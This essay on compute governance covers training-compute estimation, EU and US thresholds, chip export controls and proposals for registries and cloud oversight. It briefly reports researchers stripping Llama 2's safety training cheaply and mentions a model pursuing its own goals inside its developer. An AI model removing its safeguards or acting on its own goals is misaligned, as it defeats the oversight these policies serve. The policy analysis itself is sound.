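# Compute governance as an AI safety lever: its rise and the doubts about compute thresholds

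## What compute is and how a threshold works

Compute governance means using control over computing power ("compute"), or knowledge of who has it, to influence how people develop artificial intelligence. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. From about 2018, a growing number of people working on AI safety argued that compute was the most practical means of governing advanced AI. In 2023 and 2024, the United States and the European Union wrote compute thresholds into their rules. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer who uses more than that number to train a model takes on legal duties. Doubts soon followed, as developers kept finding ways to reach the same results with less training and began to improve performance by running finished models for longer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained strong models cheaply.

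### Chips and operations

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text from the internet. Algorithms are the instructions that set the model's design and training procedure. Compute is the hardware that carries out those instructions on the data. Skilled people have to combine all three. Datasets and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can easily copy them, but chips are physical objects, and only a handful of companies can make the best ones. Much of the political interest in compute starts from this difference.

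Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, originally developed for rendering images. A GPU performs a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. One such calculation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Total FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has covered and FLOP per second to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Its successor, the H100, has a top speed of nearly 1,000 trillion FLOP per second.

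### Training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. In pre-training, the first and historically the largest stage, the developer runs a huge body of text or other data through the model, altering the parameters slightly each time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which continues the process on smaller, more specific datasets, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. The share has since risen for some models.

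Once a model is in service, it uses further compute to answer each request, a stage called inference. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service handles so many requests that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds lawmakers chose count only the compute used to make a model, so they leave out inference for its users.

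### Two ways to estimate training compute

Few developers publish a figure for training compute, so outsiders often have to work it out. Two methods are standard, and a developer may use either under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

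Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Real clusters fall well short of that because chips have to wait for data from memory, results from other chips, or earlier steps of the calculation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the cluster achieves. At 40% utilisation, the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

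The 40% is an assumption. *Estimation*, a method page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the range at 20–60%. For the same cluster, that gives between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the model:

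training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of six. For each token, the computer first makes a forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction. This uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. A backward pass then runs from the model's last layer to its first. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its input. It needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the whole cycle takes about as many as three forward passes, or six operations per parameter per token.

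The rule fits older models closely. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses the rule, and estimates 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. GPT-3 has more than twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took less than a fifth of the compute. This is one reason the European Commission counts operations instead of parameters, since the number of operations depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data.

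The formula needs correcting in some cases. Mixture-of-experts models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time counts as 40 billion. Very long training texts add operations that the formula ignores, though the effect is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtain 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

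Llama's training compute can also be checked against the hardware. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later additions, lists about 16,000 H100 chips and 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. At the H100's peak speed, that much time would yield 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two methods agree if the chips ran at about 35% of peak, which is ordinary.

A developer who knows its own chips and data can thus get close to the true number, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30%. Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, with margins of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its GPT-4 estimate is in the widest class because it relies on secondhand reports. In that class, an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 10²⁴ to nearly 10²⁷.

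People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training because, they argue, the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, fine-tuning adds little, and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. EU law also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. If a developer generates 100 samples with a model and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The law excludes failed experiments, safety tests, and the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model in distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A distilled model's official total may therefore be far smaller than the compute that went into it.

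### Scaling laws

The argument for attaching legal duties to a count of operations begins with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's loss and its size, training data and training compute. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts the next token, preferably in text it was not trained on. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as size, data and compute grow together, and that each compute budget has a best balance between size and data. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models that shows lower loss for larger training runs. Scaling laws let a developer forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones.

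Lower loss is an imperfect sign of greater capability and a worse sign of greater risk. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what the 13-billion-parameter version used. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. Even so, the smooth loss curve did not let anyone predict when the model would start to add correctly. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute predicts average performance across many tasks only weakly and is unreliable for any single task. Risk also depends on what the capability is, who wants to misuse it, how many people rely on the model, and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, accept that compute is a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

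### What crossing a line does

The example run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls between the two best-known legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a third of the run's size. The American threshold, set in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, was 10²⁶, more than three times the run's size. At 20% or 60% utilisation, the run would still fall between the two.

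| Training run or legal line | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| **EU AI Act** | **10²⁵** | European Commission |
| Example run: 10,000 chips, 90 days, 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Arithmetic |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Erben and colleagues |
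| **US executive order of 2023 (revoked)** | **10²⁶** | Heim and Koessler |

A developer whose model crosses the European threshold may still train and sell it. However, the European Commission presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Notification can be due before training starts, because a developer has to reserve chips for a run of this size and can calculate the total compute in advance.

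A developer can challenge the presumption with evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The American order similarly obliged companies to notify the government of large training runs, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Heim and Koessler say a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, and that the results of that examination should determine which safeguards each model needs.

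### Three uses of compute in governance

Training thresholds are easy to confuse with two other policies that involve compute. A training threshold applies to a particular model and the company that makes it. It is measured in total FLOP, and exceeding it triggers a set of duties.

Governments use chip controls to restrict who may buy advanced chips or the equipment for making them. The technical limits depend on the chip's performance, regardless of what model the buyer plans to build. The best-known example is the American restrictions on sales to China. Chip controls are meant to deny buyers computing capacity, whereas a training threshold leaves the developer's capacity unchanged.

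An agreement to limit or monitor compute would bind the states or companies that accept it. They might promise to keep training runs below a ceiling or to disclose their large clusters, and they would need some way to check on one another. Sastry and colleagues explore several possible mechanisms, though they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. These include an international registry of AI chips, a physical limit on the connections between chips to cap the compute that anyone can combine in one run, and joint control by several parties over risky training runs, so that none could proceed alone.

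An inspector can check a declared run by comparing the hardware estimate with the one from parameters and tokens and asking about any large gap. Finding an undeclared run is much harder. Erben and colleagues suggest a database of large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers, and protection for whistleblowers, but they doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

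A single legal text can combine these policies. The American order of 2023 also required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed in FLOP per second to report them, even if nobody trained a model on them. The policies also have different weaknesses. If a new technique lets a developer train a strong model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that model falls below the European threshold, and an agreed ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would not prevent its training either. Chip controls may lose less of their effect, because a competitor with more chips can use the same technique on a larger scale.

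## From training trends to chip controls, 2018–2022

Hwang made the case for governing AI through its hardware in March 2018, two months before the best-known measurement of how much hardware AI was using. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) argued that governments could monitor hardware more easily than software or data, because the industry that makes it is more centralised and users find it harder to evade the rules. In his view, governments could already use hardware as a lever through export controls and trade policy, and could also support domestic chipmakers or set standards for the chips that run finished models in everyday products.

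Hwang relied on the history of machine learning and the structure of the chip industry rather than a dataset of training runs. Researchers proposed neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, in the 1950s and 1960s, but the computers of the time were too weak for them. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet became the first entry in a well-known image-recognition contest to bring the error rate below 25%. Hwang thought a lack of computing power would have prevented this result earlier, even if the data had existed. He also expected compute to become more important, because systems that learn in simulation or by playing against themselves need more computation and less real-world data.

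He worried mainly about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states. He also warned that compute might not remain a useful lever, because new methods that learn from fewer examples or transfer knowledge between tasks could reduce the need for it. Dependence on scarce chips would give people a reason to invest in such methods.

### OpenAI's trend and its corrections

On 16 May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a roughly tenfold increase each year. This compute had grown 300,000 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Moore's Law, the tendency of chips to double their transistor count about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

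The chart showed 15 systems. For most of them, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the model directly. For the rest, they used the hardware method and usually assumed a utilisation of about a third. For AlexNet they used both methods, getting about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ by the hardware method. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

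OpenAI used compute as a forecasting tool. Progress in AI also depends on algorithms and data, but compute was "unusually quantifiable", so it offered a way to judge how quickly capabilities might grow. The post advised starting work on safety and malicious use early, but did not propose restricting chips. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the one in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models today. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations), some 18,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero by OpenAI's own ratio.

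AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* copies the text of OpenAI's original post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's Law. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months and two years. In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added systems going back to 1959. They found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012 and then grown much faster, though they claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for the early results.

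Researchers who repeated the count with newer systems made a more serious correction. In 2021 they estimated a doubling time of 6.2 months from 2012 onward, which they revised to 5.7 months in 2022. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months gives growth of about 200,000 times, while doubling every 5.7 months gives about 1,500 times. OpenAI's chart had only 15 systems, so the two very large game-playing runs at its end, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, could have strongly affected the slope. Lennart Heim, who took part in the recount, became one of the main advocates of compute governance.

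Cost was another reason to doubt that the 2018 trend could last. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI's own figures support this. The post estimated that hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, so at 3.4 months per doubling, the largest project would have absorbed the entire budget in about five years if chips had become no cheaper. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually slow the trend but thought the limit was still far away.

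Even at the revised rate, compute was growing far faster than Moore's Law. But the growth rate matters for any compute threshold written into law, because it determines how quickly ordinary projects reach the threshold. The largest training runs grow tenfold in 11 months at the 2018 rate and in 19 months at the revised rate.

### Compute on the AI governance agenda

People who worried about catastrophic risks from AI soon took up both ideas. In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). It draws on Hwang's paper and OpenAI's trend, and addresses scholars, policymakers and philanthropists concerned with extreme outcomes such as a war between great powers or the loss of human control over superhuman systems.

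Dafoe mostly treated compute as something to measure. He listed it beside talent, data, insight and money as a likely key input to AI progress, and asked whether researchers could track who had how much of each. A model of how these inputs produce better AI might help predict sudden jumps, for instance if a lot of hardware became available at once. He raised compute as a possible lever only in a question, which he left unanswered, about how states or companies might partly or completely close "AI research or assets (like compute)".

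Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe discussed the problem of verification, which compute would later seem to solve. He thought countries were more likely to agree on limits to AI if they could check compliance easily, publicly and quickly, and he judged this harder for AI than for other fields of arms control. He hoped technical research could help. One of his models for an international institution was an agency that would itself control the dangerous materials, as American planners had proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War. He did not name chips as the material, but later writers did, and proposals to register chips or put large training runs under joint control follow the same logic.

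The group behind this work was small and closely connected. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe counted "almost a dozen" people working on the governance problem. GovAI's annual report for 2018 lists the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as funders. In the agenda's acknowledgements, Dafoe thanked Amodei, one of the two people behind OpenAI's trend. He also thanked Miles Brundage, Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn, who all soon worked on proposals about compute or at the institute that did most to connect AI with chip policy.

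### Compute as a way to check claims

In April 2020 Brundage, then at OpenAI, and 58 co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. They moved from measuring the industry to checking what individual companies said. They wanted AI developers to make claims that outsiders could test, and three of their ten recommendations concerned hardware.

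They asked companies and universities to develop security features for AI chips. Specialised AI chips lacked the secure enclave found in some ordinary processors, an isolated area that protects data and programs even from an intruder who has broken into the rest of the machine. A chip with suitable protection might be able to guarantee that a model never leaves it, which would make theft harder. They also asked governments to fund computing power for academics, so that people with no financial interest in a model could examine it or try to reproduce the developer's results.

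The hardware proposal in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) that most resembles later laws was for at least one AI laboratory to account in great detail for the compute behind a single project and report whether others could do the same. An auditor could then compare the compute a company owned with the compute it had declared, and ask about hidden work if the company had much more than it had reported using. The paper acknowledged that the count would be difficult, because developers use numbers of different precision within one training run, mix several kinds of hardware and start from models that somebody else has trained. Partly for these reasons, it did not recommend mandatory comprehensive reporting.

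They also saw cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, as a promising place to act. Even large AI laboratories relied mainly on the cloud, and each provider served many customers. Providers already checked customers' identities and banned certain uses, so they could extend those rules to cover AI misuse.

Compute was becoming a lever, though a mild one, since none of the proposals would have stopped a training run. The 2020 report acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much compute drove progress. Many of its signatories kept working on the subject, and ten of them co-wrote the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which had 19 authors.

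### Georgetown's work on the chip supply chain

Four of Brundage's co-authors, including Toner, Flynn and Saif Khan, worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's analysts examined exactly where a government could intervene in the chip industry, a question Hwang had left open. They wrote mainly about national security and competition with China, and treated compute as a lever from the start.

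In CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, Khan and Alexander Mann argued, like Hwang, that hardware is a better target for controls than software or data. Developers cannot easily substitute older or more general chips, because these use far more energy and time for the same work. Khan and Mann estimated that such substitutes could cost tens to thousands of times as much. Their figures for the cost of training are less certain. They gave $100 million as a possible cost for a leading system in one place and tens of millions in another, whereas OpenAI had estimated two years earlier that even buying the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million. Their argument depends only on the relative cost, however, because a state that can obtain only old chips falls behind whether a run costs $5 million or $100 million. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a shorter paper on the same subject,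 cites OpenAI's trend in its notes.

The supply chain offered several points of control. American firms dominated chip design and the software that designers use, while firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States ran most of the factories able to make the best AI chips. Those factories depended on machines from a few countries. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, as the key constraint on China. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential photolithography equipment for features of 45 nanometres and below. CSET ranked American and Japanese machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of material as further choke points, and forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade.

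In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) saw almost no way for China to build modern chip factories, or keep them running, if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it the necessary machines. They expected this to hold for the foreseeable future. Their forecast depends on a judgement about how quickly Chinese engineers could learn to replace the machines, which cannot be made from market shares alone.

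CSET's analysts did not at first want to ban AI chips. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* called them "not yet a promising target". It argued that if the United States cut off chips while China could still buy the machines to make them, China would build its own factories, and American suppliers would lose both the market and their leverage, so controls on the machines had to come first. As late as January 2021, in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan recommended policies that would keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips, a strategy that assumes China can go on buying at least some of them. A ban denies the buyer computing power at once but uses up the leverage that dependence creates.

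### The controls of October 2022

The United States had restricted exports of some chip technology for years. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) surveyed the existing export control lists, including the Commerce Department's own and those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports with both civilian and military uses. By 2019 the United States had also started to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went much further and restricted AI chips as well.

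The Bureau created a new category for advanced chips, 3A090, and another, 4A090, for computers that contain them. An exporter needed a licence to sell either to China. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules set performance limits instead of naming products, so that they would cover the whole industry. A chip fell into the category if it reached both of two limits:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

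data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The score accounts for precision because a chip can perform more operations per second when each uses shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit. It also transfers 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 easily exceeded both limits, while the V100 of 2017 met neither. The transfer limit mattered because slow connections between chips lower a cluster's utilisation.

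The rules also required a licence to sell an otherwise unrestricted item if the seller knew that the buyer would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Makers of certain advanced manufacturing equipment needed a licence to supply chip factories in China and Macau, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* explains. The rules covered some chips made abroad with American technology, too. The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) predicted that the rules would change the strategies of chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea as well as in China.

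The Bureau said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve military planning and autonomous systems, and to commit human rights abuses. It did not present the rules as protection against accidents with advanced AI or a loss of human control. The controls resemble CSET's ideas in that they target chipmaking machines, and Washington restricted some of these machines before it restricted AI chips, as CSET had recommended. This does not establish that CSET influenced the rules, and cutting off chips went against its 2021 advice to keep China reliant on imports. The documents do show that some of the same people worked on both AI governance and chip policy before the government acted.

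### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one of the two figures. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but cut its transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with its transfer rate also cut, followed in 2023.

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
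|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | Nearly 16,000 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | Nearly 16,000 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |

The slower connection was a limited handicap. Engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data, and calculations within each chip still run at full speed. According to Allen (2025), the Bureau itself concluded that the adapted chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained models on H800s.

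In October 2023 the Bureau closed the gap by dropping the transfer limit. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it transferred data. Buyers could still have combined many smaller chips that each scored below 4,800, so the Bureau added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring 1,600 or more needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or higher. The revision also extended the controls to more manufacturing equipment.

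Neither the original nor the revised limits restricted Chinese developers' use of computing power they did not own. The Congressional Research Service noted that Chinese AI firms could still train models through cloud providers inside or outside China. A company that could no longer buy an H100 could therefore rent one abroad, from the kind of business that Brundage and colleagues had singled out in 2020 as a promising place to intervene.

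## The case for governing AI through compute, 2023–2024

The chip controls of October 2022 showed that a government could withhold computing power from a rival country. People concerned with AI safety asked whether control over hardware could also make AI development safer everywhere, including in the United States. During 2023 they proposed licences, checks on cloud customers and ways to verify training runs. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues combined most of these ideas into one argument. A month later Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), who had all contributed to that paper, summarised the argument in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* for readers of the legal website Lawfare.

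The argument starts from how much compute advanced AI uses. According to Sastry and colleagues, the training compute of notable systems grew 350 million times in 13 years. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so cheaper chips alone would have raised compute by a factor of 40 to 90. Developers made up most of the difference by paying for ever larger clusters, because larger runs reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which uses more compute than some other AI methods, biases them towards finding compute important, but they defend it because deep learning dominates the field.

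### Four properties of compute

The case for governing AI through compute also depends on governments being able to control it. Sastry and colleagues argue that they can, citing four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because large clusters use a lot of power and need large, expensive sites. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would need more than 25 megawatts before cooling, since Nvidia's eight-chip machines draw 10.2 kilowatts each. A large data centre can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. By one estimate, only about 140 sites in the largest class existed in 2023. A state could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, at extra cost.

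Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Algorithms have neither property, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. A regulator who knows a cluster's capacity can work out whether it could have carried out a training run of a given size.

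The supply chain is concentrated, as CSET's analysts had already found. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

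| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgement of the industry at one moment, and some are likely to last longer than others. Lennart Heim, who led compute research at GovAI, discussed several of these properties with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in June 2023, in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, but described the concentrated supply chain as a "state of affairs", which could in theory change. Detectability also depends on developers continuing to need very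 large clusters in one place.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues say that control of compute would make governments better able to know who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influence who can build which systems and when (allocation), and prevent or punish breaches of the rules (enforcement). They list four mechanisms for each and present them as possibilities to study.

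An international chip registry would make it easier to see who owns advanced chips. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier, and every seller and reseller would report the transfer to a shared ledger. Auditors could then look for missing chips and hold the last registered owner responsible. Smugglers could not easily make unregistered chips of similar quality, because few factories can make them. It was still unclear how to attach an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Even a complete registry would show only who owned the chips, not who used them, and most data centres that can train large models rent out their capacity.

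The most ambitious allocation mechanism is a compute reserve, somewhat like a national oil reserve. One government, or several together, would buy most or all of the best AI chips at market price and release them at a chosen speed. Sastry and colleagues imagine a review every six months. If the reviewers thought AI was advancing too quickly for society to adapt, they might fill only half of each outstanding order and hold back the rest for at least six months. Meanwhile the reserve could rent out the chips for other work, such as rendering graphics. Buying at market price would preserve the incentive to build chip factories, which a simple production quota would weaken. But the reserve would need a great deal of money at the start, its chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and its purchases would probably raise prices for everyone else. Governments already allocate compute in a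 much milder way by giving academics subsidised time on public computers.

Enforcement could be built into the chips. Heim estimated in the 2023 interview that the slower connections of Nvidia's adapted chips for China raised the cost of training by only 10%, or perhaps 30%, and thought that a tenfold penalty or more might be needed. Sastry and colleagues describe a different design, in which a chip communicates at full speed with a fixed group of other chips and very slowly with any chip outside it. A laboratory with a hundred chips would be unaffected, but training across ten thousand would be extremely inefficient. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that no such chip existed in 2024.

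Experience with limits of this kind was discouraging. Nvidia had once programmed its gaming chips to slow down when they detected the memory pattern typical of mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. But the company accidentally released software without the restriction, hackers stole some of its source code, and users eventually got round the limit. Heim told Wiblin this showed that a chip can recognise a forbidden task only if its designers know exactly what the task looks like, which is much harder for AI than for Ethereum. It also showed, he said, that people will spend heavily to break any mechanism that matters to a state. A limit on connections does not require the chip to recognise what it is computing, but the buyer has the chip and can still tamper with it.

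### From governing chips to governing AI

Even perfect control of chips would not amount to control of AI, because it is the trained model that can cause harm, and Sastry and colleagues rate models low on detectability. Their case for governing AI through chips also depends on the claims that the most serious dangers come from models that take enormous amounts of compute to train, and that governments have to act during training because acting later would be too late.

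Sastry and colleagues want rules on the development of AI models as well as on their use, although most industries are regulated through the use of their products. They argue that regulators would struggle to find every copy of a model, because a person can run one on relatively few chips, and developers may publish a model's parameters or thieves may steal them. The damage a model does also need not be proportionate to how widely people use it. If someone uses one copy to design a pathogen, the design can spread without the model. A model that pursued goals of its own might do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer had access. Sastry and colleagues think governments can monitor development most feasibly through compute.

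The argument is persuasive for stolen and secretly used models but weaker for models that developers give away. In 2023, researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters Meta had published. Even a regulator who had supervised Meta's entire training run could have prevented this only by stopping the run or forbidding publication, which would have required judging the danger in advance.

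Specialised models are a clear exception to the first claim. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. If a model of that size could help someone design a biological weapon, a rule strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. Sastry and colleagues accept this and say that compute governance suits risks from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models". Whether training compute tracks risk even among those models also became disputed in 2024.

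It is also hard to tell what chips are being used for, even when their location is known. The simple instructions a chip receives do not reveal their purpose, and most large data centres also run work unrelated to AI. However, an operator can often distinguish training a model from serving a chatbot without looking at anyone's files, because a cluster that serves a chatbot constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster usually reads data stored nearby.

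The hardest problem is that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability over time. Heim and colleagues reply that the same improvements also help the leaders, so the best models of the day will still come from a few companies with huge clusters, as long as extra compute continues to improve results. This reply is enough if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as with a military advantage. It does not help if the danger comes from an absolute ability, such as giving competent advice on making a pathogen, because the number of people who can train such a model grows every year, however far ahead the leaders are.

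The argument that governing chips is a way to govern AI holds only for general models at the frontier whose developers keep the parameters secure, and only while training them takes thousands of chips in a few places. In 2023, the models that worried people most fit this description.

### Licences and cloud providers

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued in 2023 for regulating the development of frontier models. Sastry and colleagues, who include Anderljung, build on that work and consider a law requiring safety measures during training. Regulators cannot punish a company for breaking such a law unless they know the training run took place, and tracking compute is one way to find out.

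In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Heim described a possible licensing system with two licences. A company would need the first before starting a training run above some size. Since the model would not yet exist, officials could assess only the developer, and Heim compared this licence to a driving licence. The second would apply to the finished model, which the company could release only if it passed evaluators' tests for dangerous abilities.

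Cloud providers would do much of the enforcement. Heim's example was a threshold that a developer could reach with about 5,000 chips in six months. At 40% utilisation, that many A100s would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, and H100s about three times as many. Regulators would ask to be told about anyone seeking that much capacity. Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were renting or buying even 1,000 chips for a couple of months. A regulator could therefore deal with a few providers instead of every AI company. After training, a provider could refuse to run an unlicensed model, and the police could ask it to switch off a model that was causing harm, as they already do with servers that host illegal drug markets. In response to the objection that developers would move abroad, Heim suggested that the United States could allow chip exports only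 to countries that enforced the same rules.

Cloud providers know little about what their customers do. Netflix runs on Amazon's servers even though Amazon has a rival video service, because it trusts that Amazon cannot see its data. However, providers have to record how many chips each customer uses and for how long to bill them. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used to train a model. It does not show whether the customer trained one large model, ten small ones or none. Janet Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that providers should also verify who their largest customers are, as banks do under know-your-customer rules.

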